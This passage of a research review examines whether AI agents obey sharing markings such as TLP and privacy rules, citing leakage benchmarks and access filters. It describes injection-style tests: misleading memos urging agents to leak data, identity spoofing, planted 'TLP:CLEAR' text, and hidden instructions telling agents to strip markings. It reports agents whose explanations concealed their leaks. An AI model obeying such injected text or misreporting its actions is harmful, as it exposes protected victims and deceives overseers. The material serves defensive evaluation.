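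| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 47.9 |

Seven of the ten models leaked more often on the marked tasks. The comparison is not paired, since the marked and unmarked groups contain different tasks, so it cannot show that the markers caused the difference. The study's appendix acknowledges this, but its conclusion states that markers worsen leakage.

The marked group is also small, at 44 tasks, so a single task changes its rate by 2.3 percentage points. For a model that leaks about half the time, chance would shift the group's rate by 7.5 points or more about one time in three. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap of 9.9 points is not much larger. The seven models' results are not independent, because all seven faced the same 44 tasks. If those tasks happened to be harder, most models would do worse on them.

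The exposure rates suggest that the groups did differ in other ways. Qwen3 30B collected unnecessary information in 34% of the marked tasks and 21% of the others. The marker can hardly explain this difference, because it is inside the sensitive text and an agent normally sees it only after opening that text.

The study does show that a marker alone is poor protection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed the sensitive fact in 27 of the 44 marked tasks. However, the models' standing instructions listed the available tools and gave no rule about confidentiality. The follow-up question was also designed to draw out that fact, so the rate does not measure how often a model would disclose it unprompted.

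In a separate group of 163 tasks, the warning was visible before the agent opened the file. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4 had to check whether a clinical trial complied with its rules. It opened a file it didn't need, which was named "confidential_assessment" and marked as protected in its metadata, and learned that a participant had wanted to withdraw but had been talked into staying. The model left this out of its report but confirmed it when the researchers asked. Unlike the public incidents, this is a clear case of a model disclosing information despite a warning, although the researchers invented the trial and the participant.

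### Restrictive labels with room to work

*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) used matched tasks and a baseline well above zero. It tested five open-weight models on 55 tasks that each depend on one missing fact, such as the terminal where a traveller will land. The agent can ask the user, check a public page or open the user's private travel account, and all three give the same answer. The experiment then added labels rating each source's intrusiveness (minimal, low or extreme), an instruction to prefer the least intrusive source, or both.

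With neither the instruction nor the labels, the agents opened the private source in 30% of the runs that completed the task. The instruction alone lowered this by about 1 percentage point, the labels alone by 7, and the two together by 15. A restrictive label can change what a model does, and it worked best here when an instruction gave the model a reason to use it. For the bank, this suggests putting a visible marking beside the text and explaining in the agent's instructions what to do about it. But Biéchy and colleagues measured which sources the agents opened, not what they disclosed, and about half of the unnecessary access remained even with both.

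Studies of disclosure also find that restrictive signals help, but by very different amounts. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) had models negotiate on behalf of fictional people with secrets. When the instructions identified the private items and the penalties for revealing them, GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of the items, down from 35.1% without that information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell only from 56.0% to 50.7%.

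An earlier paper with the same name, *MAGPIE* (2025), found a far larger effect for GPT-4o. That model leaked in 54.3% of cases with a general warning about privacy, but in only 5.7% when the instructions named the private item and set a penalty for revealing it. Llama 70B barely improved, from 87% to 82.5%. The penalty may account for part of GPT-4o's improvement. In both papers, the restriction came from the agent's own instructions, which a model may follow more reliably than a label on a document it has fetched.

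*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested workplace agents that serve several people. A cue that a detail was private lowered the violation rate only from 18.0% to 16.5%. The rate was 4.9% when the agents received a version without the private detail. A scheduling agent, for example, needs to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

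### The missing test of TLP

A search of research preprints up to December 2026 found no experiment that changes a TLP colour, a STIX marking or a government classification and then measures what a model discloses. Companies may have run such tests privately.

In the closest work on threat intelligence, Vasan and colleagues planted details of invented victims in real incident reports and asked three models to find what to remove. They changed the goal in the prompt rather than a marking. GPT-5.5 missed 1 of 92 identifying values when the prompt put the victim's privacy first, and 10 when it put the report's usefulness first.

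The difference was larger for ten phrases that described a victim's industry, size or region without naming the victim. GPT-5.5 removed all ten under the privacy prompt but only three under the other prompt. An account manager who asks the bank's agent for a persuasive warning gives it something like that other prompt, so a phrase about a mid-sized credit union in a particular region could easily stay in the warning.

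Research on government markings has mostly asked other questions:

- *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) removes leftover classification markings from diplomatic cables so that models must judge sensitivity from the content.
- *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes a design based on NATO clearance levels.
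- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests clearance rules on a GPT-4.1-mini agent over five trials, but program code enforces the rules, so the test does not depend on the model obeying a marking.

Results for ordinary English labels may not carry over to TLP. The restriction in "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY" is clear from its words, but a model can follow AMBER+STRICT only if it has the definition. It also has to determine whether a particular recipient belongs to the permitted audience. None of the label experiments above required a model to release a fact to one person and withhold it from another because of the fact's label.

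### An experiment for the credit union bulletin

A direct test would start with several hundred bulletins like the ISAC's, each about a different invented victim. The agent would receive every bulletin in four versions that differ only in how the description is marked:

1. no label;
2. TLP:AMBER+STRICT;
3. TLP:CLEAR;
4. TLP:AMBER+STRICT, with "TLP:CLEAR" inside a quoted phishing email, as an attacker might write it.

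The bank's head of security would then ask the agent for a briefing, and an account manager would ask it for a warning to send to a business customer. Under AMBER+STRICT, the agent may name the victim in the briefing but not in the warning. A model that understands the label should therefore treat the two requests differently. A model that simply becomes cautious when it sees a label would withhold the name from both, and a test that included only the customer warning would wrongly count this as success.

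The agent must sometimes identify the victim when the bulletin has no label, or the experiment cannot show that a label reduces disclosure. The account manager should therefore ask for a convincing real example, and the agent's basic instructions should not already forbid sending sensitive content. A short pilot could check that the agent identifies the victim in roughly half of its replies when the bulletin is unlabeled. The experimenter would then repeat every trial with an added instruction that explains TLP, since Biéchy and colleagues found that labels and instructions worked best together.

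The type of recipient should also stay the same throughout. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, GPT-4o leaked more when the prompt described the recipient as an agent, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no difference. If some customers were people and others agents, that difference could hide an effect of the label or be mistaken for one.

Code could check each message for the victim's name. A reader with a list of possible victims, including their sizes and regions, would then try to identify the victim from the message, which would catch descriptions that reveal the victim without naming it. The experimenter should also check that the head of security received everything useful, because an agent that wrote nothing would pass both of these checks.

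About 90 bulletins for each label would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disclosure from 50% to 30%. Showing that the remaining disclosure rate is below 1% would take about 300 bulletins with no leaks. With 300 bulletins, four versions, two requests and two sets of instructions, each model would need 4,800 runs. Gupta and colleagues paid an average of $0.24 per run, including scoring, so the test would cost about $1,150 per model at that price. Writing 300 believable bulletins and getting an ISAC to confirm who may see each one would probably be harder than paying for the runs.

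## Tests of whether agents follow disclosure rules

A marking changes what a model discloses only if the model applies a rule about who may receive what. Researchers have tested whether agents follow several kinds of rules other than TLP, including ordinary privacy norms, a company's access rules and written bans on sending particular facts.

### Contextual integrity

Many of these tests use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a disclosure is proper if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may share with a doctor but would not expect to reach a bank's loan officer.

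In the theory, a disclosure has a sender, a recipient, a person it concerns, a type of information and a "transmission principle" (the condition under which the information may be shared). If the bank's agent names the credit union to the head of security and then to a business customer, only the recipient differs, but the second disclosure is improper.

A TLP label works much like a written transmission principle, but the source chooses the label, whereas the norms in contextual integrity come from what people in that setting expect. A model with good social judgement could therefore still break TLP. For example, naming the victim in a warning to a worried client can seem helpful, even though AMBER+STRICT forbids it.

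### Agents that have to infer the rule

AgentCIScope, a benchmark by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives agents 936 office tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. Each task has a hidden list of facts that the agent must not send to particular people. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email an engineering manager about job candidates. The files include a note that one applicant disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. The manager is allowed to know the application's status but not to see the background check. An agent running GPT-6 Astra put the note in the email.

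The researchers reworded the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a "complete and precise" email in the source's own wording, but no request asks for protected facts outright. Another model, GPT-5.4, then compared what the agent sent with the hidden list. Its verdict matched a human's in 92% of a sample of 50 tasks.

Guo and colleagues ran every task five times on 12 combinations of model and agent software. The table shows seven of them.

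| Model and agent software | Tasks leaked in a single run | Tasks leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

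These rates are much higher than an office should expect from ordinary requests, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked. The agents never saw the list, so a leak shows poor judgement about an unstated norm rather than disobedience. The differences between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked a third more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so a bank that tests a model in one product should test it again before using it in another.

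Leak rates also varied by type of fact. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The credit union's name is more like a booking detail than a card number in this respect.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found a similar spread using 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace of six applications. They counted paraphrases as leaks, as well as copies. The 15 agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios on average, again on tasks selected for causing leaks. GPT-5.4's rate was unusually low at 18.8%, but it had refused 41.9% of the tasks. Among the tasks each model attempted, GPT-5.4 leaked in 32.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 14.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%.

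Goel and Gurevych then tried telling three of the models more about the rule. In the version most relevant to markings, the agent had to list the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. This reduced average leakage on attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2%, and agents included everything they should in 86.3% of tasks, up from 63.2%. The models evidently had some ability to separate permitted from forbidden content but often did not use it unless prompted. DeepSeek V4 Pro still leaked in 29.1% of the tasks it attempted, down from 92.4%.

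Researchers disagree about whether more capable agents inevitably leak more. Sharma and colleagues tested seven open-weight models and found that those that shared more of the necessary information also shared more private information, a link they call a structural feature of current systems. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that completed more tasks tended to reveal more. But Claude Opus 4.7 shared everything necessary in 81.2% of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios while leaking in few of them, so the link is at most a tendency, and a bank need not accept frequent leaks to have a useful agent.

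### Written access rules

TLP gives a model an explicit rule, as a company's access policy does. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) ran an early test of whether models follow such a policy in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, using an invented company of 45,233 employees. Employees could see their own data, and could see a colleague's only if they worked in human resources or supervised that colleague. The model received these rules, a question and six employees' records, including the one needed to answer. It had to reply with the requested fact or a fixed refusal, so software could grade almost every answer by comparing strings.

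The table gives the percentage of correct responses for four of the seven models. The last column covers tests in which users tried to get around the rules by claiming to be someone else, in text formatted like the model's own instructions.

| Model | Answered permitted requests | Refused forbidden requests | Handled false claims correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 57.6 | 44.5 |
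| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5 | 24.1 | 45.3 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 94.6 | 34.5 | 13.6 |

Llama 3.3 mostly gave the correct fact to whoever asked, so it would score very well on a test that contained only permitted requests. GPT-4o had the opposite problem with supervisors. They were always entitled to an answer, but it handled only 59.3% of their requests correctly. An agent with that weakness might withhold an AMBER warning from a client who was entitled to it.

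Those models are now old, but *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, concludes that even strong models still handle conflicting permissions and role-based access poorly. Newer tests also show that some recent models still break rules they have been given. Because these tests use different tasks, their rates cannot be used to measure how much models have improved since Grok-2.

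### When another document overrides the rule

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a rule conflicts with a document the agent reads during its work. The agent had to prepare a product offer by filling in the arguments of a tool call (the values it passes to the tool). It had a fictional customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but was not supposed to include them.

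Most sessions included a memo claiming that the tool needed these details. The weakest version was a simple request, and the strongest cited a compliance lead who had overridden other instructions. Dong and colleagues combined six levels of pressure, one of which had no memo, with four versions of the privacy policy. They ran each combination once on each of five models, then used code to search the arguments for exact copies of the four values.

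| Policy the model saw | Sessions with a leak, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No privacy rule | 20 |
| A general instruction to minimise data | 18 |
| A ban on sending the four values | 14 |
| The same ban, tied to this purpose and destination and placed above any memo | 8 |

With the strictest policy, neither DeepSeek model leaked in any of its six sessions, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of their 18. A carefully worded rule can therefore work well on one model and fail on another, although six sessions per model are too few to rank the models reliably.

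Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall count, with leaks in 5 of 24 sessions, but this probably understates how often it leaked. The software could recover the arguments from only 14 of its responses and counted the other 10 as free of leaks. Across all the models, sessions with a leak disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four values.

The agents' explanations often did not reveal the leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and never described an exception to the policy, so a reviewer who read only their explanations would have missed these leaks. The experiment stopped before any tool ran, and a separate check of the tool arguments could still have blocked the leaks.

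A model may also leak information when nobody pressures it to. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted passwords and other credentials in files, databases and web pages, then gave agents routine work across several connected tools. The tasks they looked at needed only a summary, report or script, so the agent could have left the credentials out. Five models carried credentials across a system boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs.

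Generic privacy reminders helped little. More specific instructions reduced the disclosure rate to as low as 0.3%, with 80.5% of tasks still completed satisfactorily, but the benefit again varied by model. The test also used credentials, which are relatively easy to protect because they have recognisable formats and nobody needs to see them in a report.

### Other agents in the conversation

In the fourth request to the bank, an insurer's agent asks about phishing. The insurer's agent could then influence the bank's agent through what it reveals or the follow-up questions it asks.

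In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) studied this influence on a simulated discussion site. They gave each of 2,533 agents a fictional person's private profile, covering subjects such as health, money and work. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote roughly 111,000 posts and replies, and another model judged whether each revealed something from its author's profile.

Priyanshu and colleagues found that a reply leaked 12.8% of the time when the reply before it had leaked, and 1.6% of the time when it had not. This is an eightfold difference, although their paper's introduction gives it as 5.1. They describe leakage as socially contagious, but some of the difference probably comes from the topic. More than 16% of items leaked on a board for introductions, compared with under 2% on boards about technical subjects. Two neighbouring replies on the introductions board are both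 likely to be personal, even if neither agent imitates the other.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the site. Some copies contained extra posts in which invented agents casually discussed their owners' private details. In half the runs, the researchers also told the agent to keep its own owner's details private. With this instruction, GPT-5's leaking posts and replies fell from 2,296 to 482, while GPT-4o's fell only from 2,624 to 2,102. These are counts, so an agent that wrote less would also appear to improve. Priyanshu and colleagues treat their leak rates as an upper bound because the judge could not fully assess whether each disclosure was appropriate.

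Longer conversations add risk too. Sharma and colleagues gave pairs of agents private profiles and a shared task, such as a negotiation between a tenant and a landlord. Extending the conversation from one turn to six increased leakage by up to three times. In six-turn conversations, the models on average fully revealed 0.8% to 4.7% of the facts they should have withheld. The profiles contained 147 facts on average, so a low percentage could still mean several disclosures. The bank could reduce this risk by letting its agent answer the insurer's question once and sending any follow-up to a person.

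### Training a model to disclose by role

All the methods described so far rely on instructions. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to give different answers to people in different roles, which they call graduated disclosure. An intern who asks about a company's results might learn the general trend, while an executive would also get the margins and acquisition plans.

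The main dataset contains invented business records with eight layers of sensitivity, and four user roles ranging from intern to executive. The model always sees the whole record, the user's role and a question. During training, it writes several answers to each prompt, and the GRPO algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The score has three parts. One rewards the required format, with the model's reasoning kept apart from its answer. Another rewards an answer whose content and detail suit the role. A third penalises specific facts that the role may not receive. In simplified form, two central terms are:

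```text
routing reward = a × (share of content the role may receive)
                 − b × (share of content it may not receive)

penalty for one leaked fact = −k × (r × confidence
                                   + (1 − r) × severity)
```

Another model acts as judge and supplies the estimates. Confidence is its rating of how likely it is that the answer reveals the fact. Severity is highest for an exact copy, lower for a paraphrase and lowest for an approximation. The letters are fixed weights, and Srivastav and colleagues made *a* larger than *b*, so the routing term rewards useful disclosure more than it penalizes excess disclosure. A bank might prefer the opposite weighting, although the separate penalty for leaked facts partly makes up for the lower weight on excess disclosure.

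They compared the method with four baselines. The first was an untrained model with the policy stated in its prompt. The second was a gate that decided only whether the model should answer or refuse. The third was a model trained to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning, and the fourth added the policy prompt to that fine-tuned model. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 14B on the business records, as percentages.

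| Method | Answers that leaked | Correct answers | Correct answers without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prompt | 46.5 | 89.6 | 48.5 |
| Answer-or-refuse gate | 61.0 | 95.2 | 37.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.7 | 96.7 | 42.9 |
| Fine-tuning with policy prompt | 34.0 | 23.5 | 16.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.3 | 96.4 | 90.3 |

The last column, the share of answers that were both correct and safe, is the best summary because a model can avoid leaks by saying nothing useful. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled that share. The gate failed because it controlled only whether the model answered, not how much it revealed. Fine-tuning had a related weakness because its examples were all complete answers or refusals, with no partial answers.

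Removing either of the two larger parts of the reward raised the leak rate. It rose to 31.2% without the penalty for leaked facts and to 29.8% without the reward for suiting the role. Without the role reward, the model also gave interns and executives answers of much the same length. The method worked less well in other tests. On clinical notes, it cut Qwen's leak rate from 58.1% under the policy prompt to 9.7%, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 45.2% to 38.4%.

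Srivastav and colleagues assume that the system has already established the user's role correctly, and they leave prompt injection to other defences. They also fix the policy during training and use ranked roles, where each rank may see everything the rank below may see. TLP has few labels and rarely changes, which would help with training. The ISACs' differing treatment of contractors and clients would be harder to teach, and each change to their rules could require more training. A bank that uses a hosted model may not be able to train it this way.

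### How comparable the results are

The tests differ in three ways that strongly affect their leak rates. The table gives the usual conditions for each.

| Test | Did the model see the rule? | Did anyone try to induce a leak? | Did paraphrases count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | No | No attacker, but tempting requests | Yes, if the judging model recognised them |
| Goel and Gurevych | Only in the trials of defences | No attacker, but scenarios selected for leaks | Yes |
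| Fazlija and colleagues | Yes | Some users lied about their identity | No, apart from answers graded by hand |
| Dong and colleagues | In three of four policy versions | A misleading memo in most sessions | No |
| Li and colleagues | Only in the trials of defences | No | No |
| Priyanshu and colleagues, controlled runs | In half the runs | Posts that encouraged sharing, in most runs | Yes, if the judging model recognised them |
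| Srivastav and colleagues | In the baselines with a policy prompt | No | Yes |

Exact matching misses paraphrases, so it gives only a minimum count of leaks. A judging model can catch paraphrases but makes some mistakes. Dong and colleagues tested for indirect leaks by changing a customer's income and checking whether the product tier in the offer also changed. The tier stayed the same in all 60 calls, but they tested only two models and one kind of inference.

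Comparisons are most useful within a single test, where the task and scoring stay the same. Clearer rules reduced leaks in the tests by Dong, by Goel and Gurevych, by Li and by Priyanshu. The size of the reduction depended heavily on the model, and no single instruction stopped leaks on every model in any of these tests. A result for a similar model is therefore weak evidence, and an operator has to test its own model with its own instructions.

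### How a small leak rate adds up

Suppose an agent leaks in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and a leak in one task makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one leak in 100 tasks is then:

```text
1 − (1 − p)^100
```

| Leak rate per task | Chance of at least one leak in 100 tasks | Average number of leaking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.3% | 26% | 0.3 |
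| 1% | 63% | 1 |
| 6.3% | Over 99% | 6.3 |

The 0.3% row uses Li and colleagues' best result, and the 6.3% row uses Qwen's rate after training. Even at 0.3%, the bank would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one leak in every 100 tasks. To keep that chance below 5%, the agent could leak in at most about one task in 2,000.

The independence assumption is reasonable for 100 unrelated bulletins, even if some are riskier than others, as long as *p* is the average rate. It fails when the agent repeats similar work. In AgentCIScope, Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks on a single run in Claude Code. Over five runs of each task, it leaked at least once on 46.0% of tasks. If the runs had been independent, that figure would have been about 86%. It was lower because the model leaked repeatedly on some tasks and never on many others.

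Leaks would probably cluster in the same way if the bank's agent answered 100 questions about the credit union bulletin. The chance of at least one leak would be lower than the formula gives, but the average number of leaks would stay the same, so the bank would have fewer days with leaks but more leaks on each. A short trial could also miss the problem if it happened to use bulletins that the agent handles well.

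### What carries over to TLP

Stating the rule for a particular recipient should also help with sharing markings. The bank's software could tell the model that this recipient is a client and must not learn who the victim was, rather than passing on only the label. Similar instructions worked best for Goel and Gurevych and for Dong and colleagues.

The pressure tests also have an equivalent for sharing markings. An account manager might forward a message claiming that a regulator requires banks to identify the victim. Some models would probably then identify the victim, even if they had been instructed to put the marking above such claims.

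Facts that don't look secret are also a problem in threat intelligence. When Vasan and colleagues asked three models to remove a victim's details from incident reports while keeping the reports useful, all three missed the same three internal network addresses. An internal address can reveal the victim's systems, but it can also help a defender understand the attack, so a model cannot tell from the address alone whether to remove it.

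The leak rates in these tests do not carry over to TLP. Most of the tests concern personal data, and models have learned many norms for handling it from their training text. Several also use tasks chosen for their difficulty. TLP could be easier for a model because the source states the sharing limit in writing. It could also be harder because the answer may depend on a contract, an ISAC's membership list, or permission the source gave by phone. The tests mostly supply such facts or do not require them.

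Under TLP, how sensitive a text looks is also a weaker guide to whether it may be shared than it is in these tests. A source can mark a harmless-looking list of web addresses RED because publishing it would alert the attacker, and an alarming account of a breach CLEAR because the victim has already gone public. A model that judges by how sensitive the text looks would get both wrong, but could still score well on a benchmark about medical records and credit cards.

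## Keeping marked material from the model and checking what it sends

A bank that does not want to rely on the model to apply sharing markings can use ordinary software instead. A retrieval filter controls which records enter the model's context, and an output check inspects each message or tool call before it leaves the bank. Both can work even if the model cannot interpret a marking such as AMBER.

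### Filtering what the agent retrieves

A retrieval filter compares a record's label with the rights of the person asking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways to build one, using the example of an insurance officer who may see only the claims in her own queue:

- **Metadata filtering** stores access rules with every passage and applies them during the search. When the policy changes, the operator has to update every passage.
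- **Separate stores** keep restricted material apart, so a search of one store cannot return anything from another. The operator has to duplicate data, and the number of stores grows quickly.
- **Post-retrieval filtering** searches everything and removes forbidden passages before the model sees them. It is the easiest to build, but if it fails, nothing else keeps those passages from the model.

OpenCTI, the threat-intelligence database that Cooper Cyber Coffee connects to Claude, restricts access by marking. An administrator gives each group of users a set of allowed markings. According to OpenCTI's *Marking restriction*, users can open an object only if they have access to every marking on it, and access to one TLP colour includes access to the less restrictive ones. If an object receives two TLP colours, OpenCTI keeps the stricter one, and an automatic import cannot lower it later.

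These rules apply to whole objects. To protect the credit union's name, the bank would have to either mark the entire payroll indicator AMBER+STRICT, which would hide the domain from staff cleared only for AMBER, or store the description as a separate object.

OpenCTI also has a separate limit for sharing, so an administrator can let analysts read AMBER material but export nothing above GREEN. No limit is set by default, and the setting covers only file exports and public dashboards, so it would not stop an agent from putting AMBER text in an email. OpenCTI's *Organization segregation* describes a paid feature that restricts access by organisation on a platform that several ISAC members or customers share. Restricting access by organisation suits AMBER better than ranking colours does.

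Agents connect to OpenCTI through a companion product, XTM One. OpenCTI's *MCP server* explains that each tool call runs with the permissions and allowed markings of the person using the agent. An account manager cleared only for GREEN therefore cannot get the credit union's name by asking an agent to look it up. But the tools also let an agent remove TLP markings if its user has the right to, and the change takes effect immediately. A quoted phishing email could contain hidden instructions telling the agent to remove them.

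A filter also depends on the database protecting its labels. OSV's *CVE-2026-35210* (2026) records a flaw that let any OpenCTI user with permission to update records remove markings such as TLP:RED by adding one header to a request. Before OpenCTI's developers fixed the flaw, a filter that worked perfectly could still have released RED material that someone had relabelled.

The user's rights also do not determine whether a hosted model may receive the text. By default, Cooper Cyber Coffee lets only CLEAR material reach the cloud model, so it would withhold the whole bulletin, in which even the advice is GREEN. The operator can relax the filter in a settings file, but the project recommends using a model on the operator's own computers for AMBER and RED material.

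### How Purview restricts Copilot

Administrators can write data-loss-prevention rules in Microsoft Purview that stop Copilot from using the contents of items with certain labels in its answers. Microsoft's example is an invented company, Contoso, that excludes everything labelled Personal or Highly Confidential. Copilot may still cite an excluded item.

Such a rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and a change to it can take four hours to reach Copilot. The rule originally covered only files in Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive storage. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) reproduces a notice extending it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere, including on a user's device.

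If the bank treated AMBER+STRICT as Highly Confidential, the rule would keep the emailed bulletin out of an account manager's draft. It would also keep the bulletin out of the head of security's morning briefing, because the rule checks the label, not who will read the answer. The label covers the whole email, so the rule would withhold the GREEN advice along with the credit union's name. The rule can also fail while the label is still in place, as the fault in early 2026 showed.

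Purview can also search for patterns, such as credit card numbers, in what a user types. When it finds one, Copilot can either refuse to answer or skip outside web searches for that prompt. The bank could add the names of known victims as a custom pattern, which would stop an employee from accidentally sending the credit union's name to a search engine. But the check covers only the text the user types, so it would miss a name Copilot had found in a file.

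### Privacy Conductor

OpenCTI and Purview both need someone to have chosen the right label. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, tested what happens when a language model chooses it instead. Their design calls for a responsible person or body to write the labels. A gate then applies them to each request:

1. The system finds documents that may be relevant but passes only their identifiers to the gate.
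2. The gate checks the requester's role and whether it applies in the current setting. A doctor doing administrative work does not get a doctor's access.
3. It checks whether the document's label lists that role among those allowed to receive it.
4. If the document concerns a particular person, the gate usually also requires the requester to have been assigned to that person. A doctor therefore cannot open every patient's chart.
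5. The model receives only the documents that pass every check.

The gate never reads the documents or the wording of the request, so a user cannot get anything released by rephrasing the request. The fourth check is a workable version of need to know. A bank could apply a similar check by linking each analyst to particular incidents.

Thornton and colleagues invented 105 clinic documents and 24 people, and tested every pairing of document and person, which made 2,520 requests. The correct policy allowed 259 and refused 2,261. With the hand-written labels, the gate got every request right. This confirms only that the code worked, because the same labels defined the right answers.

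They then had six models label the documents, running one model both with and without its reasoning mode. Each model read each document once, chose one of seven sensitivity levels for it and listed which of six roles could receive it. The instructions included the clinic's general rules, such as sending financial records to billing staff. Everything else, including the gate, stayed the same.

| Model that wrote the labels | Correct sensitivity level | Correct list of roles | Requests wrongly allowed | Requests wrongly refused |
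|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 |

The gate wrongly allowed between 0.4% and 2.8% of the requests it should have refused. These rates look low partly because 1,620 of those requests came from people in an unrelated part of the clinic. The gate also wrongly refused between 10% and 39% of the requests it should have allowed. With GPT-5.4's labels, it leaked least but refused 100 of the 259 proper requests, and staff who were refused that often would soon look for a way around it.

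Every wrong decision came from the list of roles. A document's text usually shows how sensitive the document is, but the list records somebody's choice about who should have it, and the text may not show that choice.

The models' labels also varied between runs. When each model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed, depending on the model. A majority vote across the five rounds did not fix this. For Sonnet 5, it wrongly allowed 66 requests, more than any single round did.

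Thornton and colleagues also asked the models to judge 214 disclosures from real court cases under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. GPT-5.4 mini did best, judging 87.8% correctly, but it approved 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. One person wrote the reference labels for the clinic test, so some of the models' "errors" there could be reasonable differences of opinion, though that would not explain why a model changed its own answer.

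### When the source gave no label

A TLP colour is more like the clinic's list of roles than its sensitivity level. A model can detect that a bulletin names a victim, but the text doesn't show that the ISAC promised the credit union not to let its name go any further. If a bulletin arrives unmarked, any colour a model assigns from the text is a guess, because only the source can decide the colour.

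Models do better at labelling tools. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework, in which central rules govern what agents may do. Its labels apply to tools, agents and databases instead of individual documents. One rule blocks an agent from sending email after it has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data.

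Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model and human reviewers independently label 80 tools. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.95 overall, but 0.87 for whether a tool returns personal data and 0.77 for how sensitive its operation is. In one disagreement, o1 rated a web-browsing tool low risk, while the reviewers rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. The researchers used the human label whenever the two differed.

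Labelling a tool is easier than working out who may read a document, because the tool's description usually explains what it does. A person can also check 80 tool labels once, whereas bulletins arrive every day. But one label covers everything a tool returns. If the bank labelled its ISAC database as sensitive, an agent would face the same restrictions after reading the GREEN advice as after reading the credit union's name. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids. For unlabelled threat information, a better default is Privacy Conductor's, which refuses any request it cannot positively approve.

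The bank's software can give each unmarked ISAC bulletin the default colour of the ISAC whose feed it came from, so the bank does not need a model for this. In OpenCTI, an administrator can set a default marking for each group of users, but must also switch the setting on for each type of object.

A model could still help by suggesting that an unmarked bulletin needs a stricter colour than AMBER. If the software never lets the model choose a looser one, a mistake may delay a warning but cannot widen the audience. Thornton and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a similar division of work in which a model drafts the descriptive parts of a label and an accountable person approves the list of recipients.

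### One reader, several recipients

The head of security may read the whole bulletin. If the agent uses the head of security's rights to write the morning briefing, the filter works as it should. If the agent uses the same rights to answer the insurer's agent, the filter supplies the same text, including the credit union's name. This happens because the filter checks the person who gave the agent the task, while TLP restricts who may receive the answer.

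The bank could instead filter by recipient, so that a reply to the insurer draws only on records the insurer is allowed to see. This works well for a simple question with one known recipient, but it fails when the agent needs restricted information to produce a result for someone who isn't allowed to see that information.

Suppose the agent has to find out which business customers received the phishing email and send them general advice. It needs the AMBER domain to search the bank's logs, but under FS-ISAC's rules it must not give the domain to customers. A filter set to the customers' rights would withhold the domain from the agent and prevent the search. If the bank used the security team's rights instead, the search would work, but the filter could not stop the agent from including the domain in its emails.

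The bank could have one agent search the logs and another write to the customers. But the first agent's list of affected customers also comes from AMBER information, so someone has to decide whether the second agent may have that list. Labels that follow data after an agent has read it suit this problem better.

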